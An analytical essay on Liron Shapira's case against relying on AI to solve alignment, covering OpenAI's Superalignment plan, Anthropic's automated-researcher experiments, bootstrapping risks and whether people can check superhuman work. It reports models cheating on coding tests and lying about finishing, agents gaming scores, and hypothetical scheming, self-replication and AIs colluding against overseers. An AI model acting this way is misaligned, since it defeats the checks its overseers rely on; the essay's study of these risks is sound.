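# Liron Shapira's case against relying on AI to solve AI alignment

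## The plan to have AI do alignment research, and Shapira's first response

AI alignment is the problem of making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend, including when nobody is checking. It looks hardest for superintelligence, an AI far better than humans at nearly every intellectual task, because people might be unable to correct a mistake. Several AI companies plan to have AI systems do much of the alignment research. Liron Shapira, an entrepreneur who hosts the debate show Doom Debates, thinks this plan requires a trustworthy AI before anyone knows how to make one. He also thinks people won't be able to check the AI's work once it is more capable than they are.

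Much of today's alignment work relies on reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. A language model writes several answers to the same request, and people say which they prefer. Developers use those choices to train a second model to predict what people would prefer. They then adjust the first model over many rounds so that its answers score higher with the second. People only have to recognize a good answer, so nobody needs to write down what makes an answer good.

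RLHF moves a model towards answers that people approve of, and those are the good answers only as long as people can tell good from bad. People can tell whether a summary of a two-page letter is right, but they can't easily tell whether one of forty thousand lines of working code opens a back door. If raters approve code that contains a back door, training makes the model more likely to write code like it.

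### OpenAI's 2023 announcement

On July 5, 2023, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, published *Introducing Superalignment*, by its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and its head of alignment Jan Leike. *Introducing Superalignment* argues that techniques such as RLHF will not scale to superintelligence, because they rely on people's ability to supervise AI, and people won't be able to reliably supervise systems much smarter than themselves. Sutskever and Leike thought superintelligence could arrive within the decade. "We don't have a solution for steering or controlling a potentially superintelligent AI," they wrote. In a footnote they mentioned two more assumptions that might fail: that models carry their good behaviour over from training into use, and that models cannot detect and undermine supervision during training.

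Their answer was Superalignment, a project to build an automated alignment researcher, an AI system roughly as capable as a human that does alignment research itself. OpenAI would then use vast amounts of computing power to scale up the work and "iteratively align superintelligence". The first AI would help people align a somewhat stronger one, that one would help with the next, and so on, a procedure called bootstrapping. Presumably the plan is attractive because no step requires anyone to supervise something vastly more capable than they are. People have to check that the first AI, whose ability is about their own, can be trusted, and each AI then helps them check the next.

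Someone still has to align the first AI researcher, and most of the technical content of the announcement is about how to do that. To train the model on work that people find hard to judge, OpenAI proposed scalable oversight, in which AI systems help people evaluate other AI systems. For example, one model might check another's code and flag a suspicious function, so that a person has to judge only that function. People will be unable to judge some tasks even with this help. For those, OpenAI hoped to understand and control generalization, meaning how a model extends what it learned on tasks that people can supervise to tasks that they can't.

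OpenAI would then validate the trained model by automating the search for problematic behaviour and problematic internals. Searching the internals (automated interpretability) matters because a model could in principle give faultless answers for bad reasons, which would be visible only in its internal computations.

The last step was a stress test of the whole pipeline. Researchers would deliberately train misaligned models and check whether their techniques caught the worst kinds of misalignment. Passing this test would only show that the techniques catch the kinds of misalignment the researchers thought to include.

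OpenAI promised this work 20% of the computing power it had "secured to date", spread over four years, and gave itself the same four years, until July 2027, to solve the core technical problems. The pledge covered only computing power OpenAI had secured by mid-2023, not what it bought later. Sutskever and Leike called the goal incredibly ambitious and did not guarantee success, but they were optimistic because some ideas had shown promise in preliminary experiments and researchers could study many of the problems on existing models. Their fairly demanding standard for success was evidence and arguments that would convince the machine learning and safety community that the problem was solved.

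AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating 'Superintelligent' AI* (2023) noted that training AI systems to do alignment research was already one of three parts of OpenAI's approach, alongside training on human feedback and training AI to assist human evaluators. Superalignment made it the main part and gave it a budget and a target date. OpenAI disbanded the Superalignment team in May 2024.

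### What the companies plan now

The plan continued in a changed form after the team ended. In an October 2025 livestream, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that the company was working towards an automated AI researcher. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI says it has built an 'automated research intern'*, Altman thought an intern-level version was plausible by September 2026, and OpenAI's target date for the full system is March 2028.

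OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on September 6, declared the first target met. OpenAI defines a "research intern" as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Fortune (2026) reported that the 2028 system would also set its own research questions. OpenAI presents alignment research as one use of such a system and one reason to build it: "An automated AI researcher can also be an automated safety or alignment researcher."

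That sentence reverses the order of the 2023 plan. Superalignment was meant to build an alignment researcher. OpenAI is now building a general AI researcher, which can work on alignment or on making the next model more powerful. Whether alignment gains from this depends on how the company divides the AI's time between the two, and on whether both kinds of research speed up equally. They may not, because gains in a model's power usually show up in test scores, while a better aligned model may be hard to tell from one that only seems better aligned.

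OpenAI's own figures suggest that its AI agents are like a capable intern who still needs a supervisor. In mid-August its research organization got 3.1 workdays of effort from agents for every workday of human labour. But people stepped in at least once in over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully, and very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning. People still set the priorities and judged which results to pursue.

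Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, has gone furthest in showing an AI doing alignment research specifically. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes an April 2026 experiment in which the company gave a group of Claude agents the open AI safety problem of whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. A weaker model supervising a stronger one is a small-scale stand-in for people supervising a superintelligence, so the problem is close to the one that Superalignment set out to solve. The agents proposed hypotheses, tested them, shared findings with one another and tried again.

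The experiment had a floor and a ceiling. The floor is the score that the weak supervisor gets on its own. The ceiling is the score of the strong model after training on correct answers. What counts is the share of the gap between them that a method recovers:

share recovered = (score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

Suppose, for illustration, that the floor is 60 and the ceiling is 80. Two human researchers recovered roughly 23% of the gap in about a week, which would be a score of 64.6. The Claude agents recovered 97%, which would be a score of 79.4. The agents worked for a combined 800 hours and used about $18,000 of computing power, or about $22 an hour.

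This is strong evidence that AI can do at least some useful alignment research, but weaker evidence for the plan as a whole. Anthropic reported that the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models, and that people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric. The rubric seems to me the more serious limit. The agents could work their way up to 97% because they had a score to improve, and that score existed because somebody had the correct answers, which nobody has for aligning a superintelligence.

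Anthropic still relies mostly on humans to choose what to work on and to know which results to trust. The company has tried to measure how long that might last. It collected 129 moments from real research sessions in which a researcher had taken a wrong turn, showed Claude models the work up to that point, and asked what they would do next. A separate Claude, which could see how each session ended, compared the models' answers with the researcher's choice. It preferred the answer from the best November 2025 model 51% of the time, and the answer from the best April 2026 model 64% of the time. Because Anthropic picked moments where the human had gone wrong, these numbers don't show that Claude's judgement is better than a researcher's in general, though the rise between the two models is informative. Anthropic's timeline gives the date when models build their own successors only as "20XX?".

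In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that AI companies publish how much of their AI research and development AI itself performs, how well people oversee the agents, and how the companies allocate computing power. Campbell (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, reported Anthropic's estimate that Claude led 26% of this work at the company in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic's own models supplied the ratings behind the estimate. Because the 26% covers all of the company's AI research and development, Claude's share of the alignment work alone could be much higher or lower.

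Outsiders can check little of this. The nonprofit evaluator METR had extensive access to Anthropic while preparing *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to keep it from other AI developers. METR added that much of that evidence had more than one plausible interpretation.

### Shapira's first response

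Shapira came to the subject from the startup world, and is the founder and chief executive of Relationship Hero, a counselling company. Since 2007 he has followed LessWrong, an online forum where people have long discussed AI risk. His biggest influence is the forum's best-known writer, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects superintelligence to kill everyone. In *AI Alignment Is Solved?!*, a debate from October 2023, Shapira said that he sometimes calls himself a "stochastic parrot" for Yudkowsky's writings. Two months later, in *Who Was Liron Shapira BEFORE Doom Debates?*, he put his P(doom) at 50% by 2040. P(doom) is his estimate of the probability that AI causes human extinction or something comparably bad, and he called the 50% a ballpark figure for anything from 10% to 90%. His interviewer gave Yudkowsky's number as 99.5%. Shapira didn't really dispute the reasoning behind that number, and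 said his own was lower because he was less confident and because of unknown unknowns. In 2026, two years after starting Doom Debates, he still said 50%, but by 2050, which is if anything a slightly lower estimate.

Shapira responded within weeks of OpenAI's announcement. In July 2023, the technology news site The Information published his opinion piece *OpenAI Wants to Harness AI. It Should Pause Instead*. He opened by explaining "superalignment" as preventing computers that match or outperform people at any task from wreaking havoc. He also reported that a team member called the group the "notkilleveryoneism" team.

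Shapira also used the announcement in an October debate with the alignment researcher Quintin Pope, who held that RLHF and training on human examples had probably solved alignment already. Shapira replied that this was more optimistic than OpenAI's position, since the company had a Superalignment project "with the admission that you do need something better than RLHF". Pope did not dispute this description of OpenAI's position, but thought the company had given too little weight to the evidence from deep learning. Shapira immediately dropped the point, saying that it didn't matter what OpenAI thought.

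Shapira was right about what OpenAI had conceded, and right to drop the point. The admission is awkward for someone who both says that RLHF is enough and trusts OpenAI's judgement, but Pope claimed only that RLHF is enough. The admission also doesn't count against the automated alignment researcher, which OpenAI proposed because it expected RLHF to fail. Shapira and OpenAI agreed about the problem in 2023, so he needed a separate argument that the automated researcher would fail too.

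Shapira still respects OpenAI's admission. In *He Leads a Top AI Research Program*, a June 2026 conversation with Kevin Zhu, who runs a training programme for AI researchers, he recalled being shocked that OpenAI would say such a thing publicly. He thinks the company is "bad for the world", but he called the statement "quite stunning and impressive", especially because he couldn't see how it helped OpenAI. He guessed that Sutskever deserved the credit and that Altman had probably never supported the statement.

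Three months later, OpenAI made a similar statement in the post announcing its research intern. The company does not yet know how to safely reach full recursive self-improvement, the stage at which AI systems develop their own successors, and it wrote that "we cannot assume that progress in alignment and safety will keep pace".

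## Whether the AI researcher must already be aligned

Critics often object that the plan is circular, because it uses an aligned AI to find out how to align AI. The numbered version below is a reconstruction. Shapira's own version is looser and differs in one important way.

1. An AI that can solve alignment for superintelligence must be a very capable general researcher.
2. A very capable general researcher is dangerous unless it is aligned.
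3. Nobody yet knows how to align such a system.
4. So the plan depends on an aligned AI researcher, and aligning that researcher is part of what the plan was meant to deliver.

The plan is circular only if aligning the AI researcher is about as hard as aligning superintelligence. If it is much easier, people could do that themselves and leave aligning superintelligence to AI. OpenAI's admission about full recursive self-improvement, which Fortune also reported, therefore supports premise 3 less than it seems to, because it concerns the end of the process, while the plan starts with one researcher that people can trust.

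### Shapira's "edging" argument

In December 2023, the podcaster Theo Jaffee asked Shapira about an AI only slightly more powerful than people. Shapira called this "edging", a sexual term for stopping just short of climax. As far as he could tell, OpenAI's plan, or at least one the company had discussed internally, was to build an AI slightly smarter than humans and almost ready to foom, stop there, and then direct it. (Foom is a very fast rise in an AI's abilities caused by the AI improving itself.) OpenAI's published target was a system roughly as capable as a human, so the AI Shapira described was slightly closer to that danger.

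He thought this imprudent because nobody knows where the threshold is, and the closer a company gets to it, the smaller the mistake needed to cross it. A company might believe it had stopped at a safe level, but a hacker could then take the system and make a tiny change, the company could make one by accident, or the knowledge of how to build the system could spread.

After Shapira said that one bit of difference in the code could cause doom, Jaffee asked whether there was any empirical evidence for that. Shapira offered none, but he explained his reasoning. He described a hypothetical system that can accept any goal and find actions that achieve it. The machinery for finding the actions is large, but the statement of the goal is short, perhaps "a few sentences of English", so replacing a good goal with a terrible one changes very little of the system. He compared this to flying nuclear bombs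 around on aeroplanes that have a button for switching off the fail-safe. He didn't think GPT-4, the leading model of the time, was dangerous enough for the argument to apply.

The argument is stronger for theft than for accidents. A thief can replace a short goal on purpose, but most accidental changes to a large program either break it or do very little. Leike later gave some support to the theft case. In *Alignment is not solved* (2026), written after he had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, he said it would be pretty easy to make an evil Claude that was no less capable. There is also some evidence about accidents, which the LessWrong developer Jim Babcock discussed with Shapira in *The Most Likely AI Doom Scenario* (2025). Babcock described a paper in which researchers trained a model to produce slightly edgy numbers, such as 420, and the model became malicious in unrelated conversations.

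Shapira's argument differs from the circular one because part of it would still hold if OpenAI aligned its first AI researcher. Aligning the researcher would break the circle, but a thief could still copy the researcher and give it another goal, and only good security could prevent that.

Jaffee also asked whether an AI could be smart enough to set up a profitable web server and still not be dangerous. Shapira said there would probably be "some kind of edging middle period", in which an AI resembled a not very clever friend who hustled and made some money, but he expected a few more breakthroughs to end it within a few years. This is a large concession, because OpenAI's plan depends on such a period. The remaining dispute is about how long it lasts and how much alignment research gets done in that time.

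Shapira (2026) added an argument about successors in June, when he debated audience members at LessOnline, a conference in Berkeley. One of them, Slava, expected future AI to consist of teams of agents organized like companies, so that people and weaker AIs could read the agents' messages to one another. Shapira agreed that a modular organization is easy to inspect by default. He worried about something more like a computer virus that spreads further than its creator intended. An AI might be aligned at first, then find that some chain of actions lets it replicate, and build a successor that also cares about replicating. The successor might lack the safeguards developers had put into the first version, and it would have a reason to make itself hard to inspect. The audience voted to move on before Slava could reply.

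Shapira didn't explain why an aligned system would begin to care about replicating, saying only that it might "for whatever reason". This is the step in his argument that most needs evidence. But safeguards can also disappear without any AI going rogue. Under a bootstrapping plan, each AI helps to build its successor because people ask it to, and an ordinary mistake in that work could remove a safeguard.

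### Starting with a human-level researcher

The usual reply to the circularity objection is that the first AI researcher only has to be about as capable as a person. Leike defended this view in July 2023, when the host Daniel Filan put the objection to him in the podcast episode *Superalignment with Jan Leike*. Filan said that an automated alignment researcher would have to be smart and creative, plan towards a goal, and be very good at thinking about misalignment, and that one might think this combination dangerous in itself. He asked what problems would be left for such a system to solve if OpenAI could align it.

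Leike thought plenty of alignment work would remain after people had aligned the first AI researcher, because a superintelligence would be vastly smarter, run at a much larger scale, and do every kind of task. He expected the first researcher to begin the bootstrapping by working out how to align the next version of itself, not to start on superintelligence straight away. He called the first researcher a "minimal viable product" for alignment, meaning that people would align something about as smart as they are and then run it a lot.

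Leike also argued that the researcher wouldn't need long-run goals. He said an AI could do useful work in small pieces, such as reading a paper and suggesting the next experiment, and a general recipe could combine the pieces. Filan objected that choosing the next experiment requires having the whole project in mind, especially if AI is to do 99.9% of the work. Leike agreed, but said people could put the wider context in the prompt. They could then train the model on whether a proposed direction looked good to them, without waiting to see how a four-year project turned out.

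Leike accepted that this might produce a less capable researcher. He thought OpenAI could tolerate that, because an AI that only does alignment research inside the company doesn't have to compete in the market. This argument was more convincing in 2023 than it is now, because a handicap in OpenAI's general AI researcher would put the company at a disadvantage to its rivals.

Leike didn't dispute premise 2, that a capable researcher is dangerous unless aligned. He said a misaligned one might present its results so that people who acted on them gave it more power. He wanted to measure how good models were at lying consistently and at copying themselves out of the company's computers, and to compare this with how much they helped with alignment research. But he denied that premise 3 would stay true of a human-level system. His team still had to work out how to align one, but he expected the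 team to succeed by extending existing methods.

Leike put the probability that some version of the plan would align superintelligence at 85%, up from about 60% a year earlier. Filan had mentioned a play-money prediction market at 15%, but that market was about success within four years. Leike was optimistic partly because RLHF had worked much better than he had expected. On the tasks OpenAI's customers were paying for, people preferred a model trained with RLHF to one a hundred times larger trained without it. He also thought that judging alignment research is easier than doing it.

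By January 2026 Leike thought the automated alignment researcher was "in sight". In *Alignment is not solved* he described the goal as a model that matches people at alignment research and that they trust more than themselves to do it well. He gave no new probability, but said he had never been so optimistic. His main evidence came from automated auditing, in which one AI tries to provoke another into misbehaving and a third judges the result. Anthropic's models improved a lot on this measure during 2025. Leike called the measure very imperfect, and said that aligning superintelligence was still unsolved.

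Other researchers disagree about how close current models are to being aligned enough for the plan. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, considers most current models pretty well aligned. The computer scientist Boaz Barak, in *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), says current alignment is not good enough for an automated alignment researcher to take over. He lists dishonesty and reward hacking (getting a high score by cheating) among the unsolved problems.

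Figures from spring 2026 support Barak. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, cites developers' tests of their own models on impossible coding tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 lied about having finished in 29% of samples.

Still, a model that cheats on an impossible test could be good enough to start the chain. According to Bowkis and colleagues, the plan requires that the first AI is not scheming, which they define as covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. Isolated reward hacking doesn't count as scheming under this definition. The requirement is weaker than full alignment, and a model that people still have to watch closely might meet it.

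The first helper may not need to be a very capable general researcher either, which would weaken premise 1. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI researchers propose training methods and data to reduce ten alignment failures. The best methods significantly reduced the failures they targeted. But the study used only failures that public benchmarks can already measure, so it provides little evidence about failures that nobody can measure yet.

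Some people reject both the objection's conclusion and Leike's confidence. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), thinks automation could fail in many ways but that people should try extremely hard to make it work. He fears that otherwise AI could speed up work on more powerful systems while safety research still depended on slow, scarce humans. His argument doesn't dispute the objection's premises. It gives a reason to take the risk, but that reason is much weaker if people can slow the work on more powerful systems. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz was more doubtful in *OpenAI launches superalignment taskforce* (2023), where he wrote that he couldn't see how the plan made the hard parts of the problem easier.

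### Babcock's window

Babcock answers the objection by denying premise 2. In his 2025 conversation with Shapira, he put the chance of doom at around 50% and described a few ways things could still go well. In one of them, AI becomes good at alignment research before it becomes goal-directed enough to try to take over. A goal-directed system chooses actions over many steps to bring about some outcome.

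He thought this possible because language models had separated intelligence from agency, which he hadn't expected. They performed near the top of the human range over a few sentences, but lost track of what they were doing on long tasks. He compared them to a visual cortex built without the rest of the brain. It can identify what is in a picture, but it doesn't deceive anyone or try to acquire another data centre, because it lacks the parts that make something an agent. If developers could stop there, he said, they would get most of the economic value and avoid most of the danger. But the AI companies were working hard to add the missing parts, because a system that can pursue goals over a long time is worth more.

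Shapira said his conclusion was similar. He too was surprised that AI had become so useful without a foom, and he compared the situation to the last base camp before the summit of Everest. But he thought the step from intelligence to agency was small. His example was AutoGPT, a simple program that repeatedly asks a language model what to do next and then does it. This is weak evidence, because AutoGPT, as Babcock pointed out, drifted off task and failed almost immediately.

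Later progress has supported Shapira on this point. Babcock said in 2025 that models couldn't stay coherent for five minutes, but OpenAI's research intern now handles some tasks that would take a person days. To do research for that long, an AI has to keep to a goal and correct its own course, so the skill that makes it a good researcher may also make it dangerous. Leike's 2023 proposal to split research into small tasks offered a way to get the research without the danger, but the companies have since moved towards longer tasks.

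Babcock had another good outcome in mind that doesn't depend on the window. An AI that is neither quite superintelligent nor quite aligned might decide that the next generation of AI threatens it as well as humanity, and conclude that development should pause. Shapira's virus-like AI builds a successor without safeguards, but an AI with other goals could have a selfish reason not to build a successor it can't control.

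### Ten generations in a row

Even if people align the first AI researcher, the alignment has to survive every later step. Suppose there are ten generations, and each keeps its alignment with probability 0.95, independently of the others. These numbers are an illustration and are not Shapira's. The chance that all ten succeed is

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) multiplies probabilities in the same way, because in its model one failed step makes the whole process fail. Developers can choose the number of steps. With more steps, each AI supervises one that is only slightly more capable, which should raise the 0.95 probability of success at each step, but there are also more chances to fail.

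The result changes a great deal if people can correct errors between generations. Suppose checks catch 80% of failures before the faulty AI starts work on its successor, and developers always repair those failures. The chance of a lasting failure in each generation falls from 0.05 to 0.01, and the probability of no lasting failure in ten generations is 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.90.

But the checks may share the blind spots of the AI they are checking. Suppose three of the five percentage points come from flaws the checks can never find, and the checks still catch 80% of the rest. The chance of a lasting failure is then 0.03 + 0.02 × 0.2 = 0.034 per generation, and the chain holds with probability about 0.71.

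| Assumption | Chance that all ten generations stay aligned |
|---|---|
| Independent failures, no correction | 0.60 |
| Checks catch 80% of failures | 0.90 |
| Checks miss three-fifths of failures entirely and catch 80% of the rest | 0.71 |
| All ten generations succeed or fail together, no correction | 0.95 |

In the last row, correlation between generations helps because there is only one gamble if the same method either works for every generation or fails for every generation. Correlation does harm when it links an AI's flaws to the checks that should find them.

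It can also make people too confident in the 0.95 figure. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each suggest the next AI is not scheming. If all ten rely on the same mistaken assumption about how models work, they can all be wrong, and anyone who treats them as independent evidence will underestimate the risk. If the true figure were 0.85 per generation, the chain would hold with a probability of only about 0.20.

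Defenders of bootstrapping expect to correct many errors. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* argues that progress has come through many successive models, so researchers don't have to get alignment right on the first try. This fits the past few years, when failures were usually visible and did limited damage. Bowkis and colleagues doubt that this pattern will continue, because a company that trusts an overly optimistic safety assessment could deploy a misaligned AI before anyone finds the error.

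Jacob Pfau, a co-author of the paper, had already raised the problem of shared errors in a response to Leike's January post. He also copied that response into the discussion of *Scalable oversight at Resolution*. He argued that human science corrects itself because separate groups make different mistakes and criticize one another, whereas copies of one model are likely to make the same mistakes. Leike agreed that this was a concern. He expected that people would still evaluate the important results themselves for some time, and could use their findings to steer the models away from shared errors.

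## Whether people can check the work of an AI abler than they are

Leike's answer to the problem of shared errors assumes that people can evaluate the important results. Shapira's second objection is that they will lose this ability as AI becomes more capable than they are. If he is right, even a company that wants to act on good alignment research would gain little from having AI produce it, because the company couldn't tell good research from research that only looks good.

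Shapira makes the point with two examples. Neither is about alignment research, so applying them to it is a reconstruction, though a short step.

### The DNA string

In his 2023 debate with Pope, Shapira distinguished between the present, when people are competent to give an AI feedback, and a future in which they won't be. People can easily tell that a model shouldn't support Hitler. But suppose a later model presents a string of DNA and asks a rater whether to put it into an organism. The rater has no idea and guesses yes. The organism infects a lot of people and seems harmless, so the rater stands by the answer, and two days later everybody drops dead. (Shapira called this a gene drive, which really spreads through breeding and not infection, but nothing depends on the biology.)

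The rater can't read the string, and waiting to see what happens doesn't help, because the harm comes late and nobody can undo it. An alignment method could fail in the same way. Reviewers might not understand why it should work, and it could pass a trial on today's models but fail on one powerful enough to do serious damage.

Pope didn't expect this situation to arise. He thinks a model's abilities stay close to its training data, so he argued that a model skilled at bioengineering must have learned from examples of good and bad actions, with labels that people can at least partly read. For example, a model that writes moving poetry has learned from poems that somebody marked as moving or not. So people should have some idea of what competent work looks like wherever a model is competent.

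But people may be able to read the label without understanding the work. Pope conceded that a model might test poems to find which ones made people cry. The label "people cried" is easy to read, but it shows only that the poem worked. A lab could also train a model on whether patients recovered, and that label wouldn't cover a side effect that nobody had thought to measure.

Shapira instead argued against the idea that abilities stay close to the data. He said that beavers build dams because evolution adapted them to do it, but people went to the moon without being adapted for that. He also mentioned AlphaZero, which learned chess without studying human games, and its successor MuZero, which started without the rules. Pope replied that people could reach the moon because they pass knowledge from one generation to the next, which beavers mostly don't do, and that this gives no reason to expect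 a similar jump for AI.

Pope also argued that if an AI generalizes further from its data, it will generalize further from feedback about good behaviour too. I think this is his best reply to the DNA example. If he is right, nobody has to judge the string, because the model will extend what it learned from cases that people could judge. OpenAI published a test of a related idea two months later.

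His other reply was that alignment methods improve along with capabilities. He compared them to car suspensions. One from the 1960s would do badly in a modern high-performance car, but engineers know how to build suspensions and will build the next one too. He noted that GPT-4 was clearly more aligned than OpenAI's first instruction-following model. He didn't expect current methods to work perfectly on superintelligence, but thought they would probably work well enough to prevent human extinction.

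An engineer can test a new car's suspension by driving it. Shapira claims that AI developers will lose their equivalent of this test, and progress made before then can't settle whether he is right.

### The student who cheats

At LessOnline in 2026, Shapira said developers mostly treat AI as a black box. They look at its outputs, check a little of what is inside, see no red flags and release it. He compared the AI to a student who impresses the teacher by getting an A without knowing the subject. The student notices that some of the possible answers are logically inconsistent and sees others reflected in a mirror. Shapira expects an AI to pass its alignment tests the same way and then do something else once it is free.

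This example is in one respect harder to counter than the DNA string. The rater didn't know the right answer, but the teacher has the answer key and still draws the wrong conclusion about the student.

An audience member, Ishan, objected that Shapira was assuming that AIs start out wanting to kill people and that training merely hides this. Ishan said that an untrained model has no inclination to kill or save anyone. In Ishan's view, Claude lies about having written good code because its developers accidentally trained it to lie while trying to make it a good coder, not because it is hiding a secret aim.

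That doesn't really answer the student example, which requires no ill will. The student cheats because cheating gets an A, and Ishan explains Claude's lies in much the same way. He and Shapira disagree about whether developers will notice. If they do, they can correct the training, as they have often done.

Shapira didn't say this. He declined to psychoanalyse "the Claude of today" and argued that the world tends towards superintelligent replicators, as it once tended towards biological life. Ishan answered that there is evidence for life now, but that he saw no good evidence for Shapira's prediction. The audience moved on before Shapira could finish his reply. Ishan made the stronger argument here, because an analogy with the origin of life gives no reason to expect an AI to cheat on a particular test.

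Slava challenged the black-box description itself by pointing to teams of agents whose messages people and weaker AIs could read. He said much of the past year's progress had come from the software around the models, which makes them reason in steps and work together. Shapira replied with his example of a virus-like AI.

Some evidence supports Slava's view. Chen and colleagues used an AI monitor to read the full records, including the written reasoning, of 1,601 attempts by AI agents to improve a model's alignment. They confirmed cheating in 39 of them, or 2.4%. In most of these, the agent had just run the same model again in the hope of a luckier score, which one agent described in its reasoning as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". But the agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, and the 2.4% includes only the cheating the monitor caught. Reading the records also can't show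 whether an honest agent's conclusion is true.

### A good adviser who can't follow the chemistry

Shapira used to argue that a chatbot trained on moral questions would give bizarre answers once the world became strange enough, but by 2025 he had given up that worry. In his conversation with Babcock, he said it was very plausible that AI would soon discuss moral decisions and trade-offs as well as the best human he trusted, and that he was surprised this was possible. Babcock, a little more cautious, pointed out that a company teaches its model principles through particular training situations, and that the model might not apply them properly in very different ones.

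Shapira doesn't think the adviser will help very much, because its intelligence is limited to about the human range. To do something big, people or the adviser would have to hand the work to a stronger system trained by reinforcement, which strengthens whatever behaviour scores well. Shapira expects that system to cheat on its tests. He also expects the adviser to have little insight into whether a major, irreversible action by the stronger system is safe.

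Babcock gave the example of an AI that proposes a 730-step sequence of chemical reactions and claims that the product will cure a disease. The overseer, who doesn't know much chemistry, can't tell whether the reactions will make a drug or nanobots that do something else. Babcock said an AI overseer faces much the same problem as a human one. Even if it knows that poisoning people is wrong, it can't object to a poison that it mistakes for medicine.

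All 730 reactions could be sound chemistry and the finished substance could still do harm, so an overseer who checks one reaction at a time might miss the danger. Such checking would work if the danger lay in one faulty step.

Shapira's argument depends on the adviser staying weaker than the system it judges. Developers could instead build the adviser from the same model, so that it knows just as much chemistry. People would then have to trust an adviser as capable as the system they were worried about. Babcock also raised this difficulty, suggesting that both AIs might have strange values and agree that the adviser will always approve, so that they can divide up the universe later.

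### Whether judging is easier than producing

Leike replies that people don't have to do the research themselves. In his 2023 interview with Filan, he said it is "fundamentally easier to evaluate alignment research than it is to do it", though he added that evaluating it still isn't easy. A researcher can read a paper and see that it has a clever idea and good experiments, even if producing it would have been much harder. An AI assistant that only helps with evaluation also has an easier job than the AI it evaluates, so it should be easier to align.

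If Leike's plan worked as he hoped, it would produce more research than people could check. He wanted AI to do up to 99.9% of the tasks, which would multiply research output by about 1,000. If judging a result took a tenth of the time needed to produce it, checking everything would take 100 times the original team's working hours. People would have to leave most of the checking to AI, and Leike agreed that they couldn't look at all the research.

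He therefore wanted to measure how well AI helps people check. Researchers take a piece of work, plant a subtle flaw in a copy, and show a person one of the two versions at random. They can then see how often people find the flaw with and without an AI assistant. They can also train a copy of the model to tell the flawed version from the original, and compare its accuracy with how often the model mentions the flaw when asked for a critique:

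gap = accuracy at detecting the flaw − accuracy at mentioning it

If, for example, the model could detect 90% of planted flaws but mentioned only 60%, the gap would be 30 percentage points, and people relying on its critiques would miss many problems it could have pointed out. Leike would find a large gap very worrying. A small gap is only somewhat reassuring, because the model may also fail to detect some flaws, and the gap doesn't include those.

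Filan's deeper worry was that if RLHF might teach a model to write answers that sound good, the same kind of training might teach an assistant to write critiques that sound good. A person working with this assistant would then be even more likely to approve the wrong things. Leike called the concern valid and important. He proposed checking for the problem with the stress test in OpenAI's plan, which uses a model deliberately trained to deceive.

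He also admitted that alignment research has no set of known correct answers to check work against. Experts disagree about which directions are promising, so their ratings might be wrong. In a preliminary experiment, his team asked people who couldn't code to find problems in code with an AI's help, but the participants didn't even know what to ask.

Bowkis and colleagues explain why judging an AI's work might get harder even if no AI is trying to deceive anyone. Experts agree on what counts as success in crisp research tasks, such as proving a theorem, but not in fuzzy ones, such as deciding what an experiment implies about a more powerful model. Bowkis and colleagues worry about the fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically wrong, and cite as an example the luminiferous aether, a medium for light waves that nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted without good evidence.

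Training for human approval makes these mistakes harder to find. Suppose an AI tends to make 100 kinds of mistake and reviewers can spot 80 of them. Training pushes the model away from those 80 but not the other 20, so reviewers soon find almost no errors even though the 20 they can't see remain. Some of these may also be unlike any mistake a person would make. An AI might give a file a name that lets the model being tested recognize the test, and a reviewer might never think to check the file name.

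Bowkis and colleagues argue that research by future AI systems could contain more errors than comparable human research, even after people have reviewed it. They have not measured this, and they say that many of today's errors are still relatively easy to catch.

### What the experiments scored

OpenAI's *Weak-to-strong generalization* (December 2023) reported the Superalignment project's experiments on whether a weak supervisor can get good work out of a stronger model. The researchers trained a small model on a task and had it label new examples, which it did with some mistakes. They then trained one copy of a large model on those labels and another on the correct answers for comparison. The tasks were language problems, chess puzzles and predicting which chatbot replies people prefer.

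The large models consistently did better than their supervisors. GPT-4 came close to the level of GPT-3.5 on the language tasks when its supervisor was at the level of GPT-2, a model from 2019. The researchers got this result with a training method that favored GPT-4's own confident answers over the supervisor's labels. But the full paper, *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, warns that plain training on weak labels left GPT-4 far short of its full abilities, and that RLHF may therefore scale poorly to superhuman models. The research group EleutherAI later tested several ways to improve on plain training, and only the confidence method showed possible signs of helping consistently.

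These experiments count against the simplest version of Shapira's argument, in which a model trained on bad approvals can only learn to win bad approvals. GPT-4 learned to give better answers than the flawed ones its supervisor trained it on. But the researchers could tell the answers were better only because they already had the correct ones, which the rater with the DNA string does not have.

The Claude agents that recovered 97% of the gap in April 2026 were working on the same problem, and their answers could also be checked against known ones. Wen, Qiu and colleagues report in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that the task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people preferred. Nine agents, each with a different research direction, trained a model with about eight times as many parameters as its supervisor. They never received the correct labels, but could submit predictions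 to a server as often as they liked and get a score back. The two human researchers had only tuned four existing methods.

The agents' best method also worked on mathematics and coding problems, but another method worked on mathematics and failed on coding. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems, the improvement was half a point, too small to distinguish from noise.

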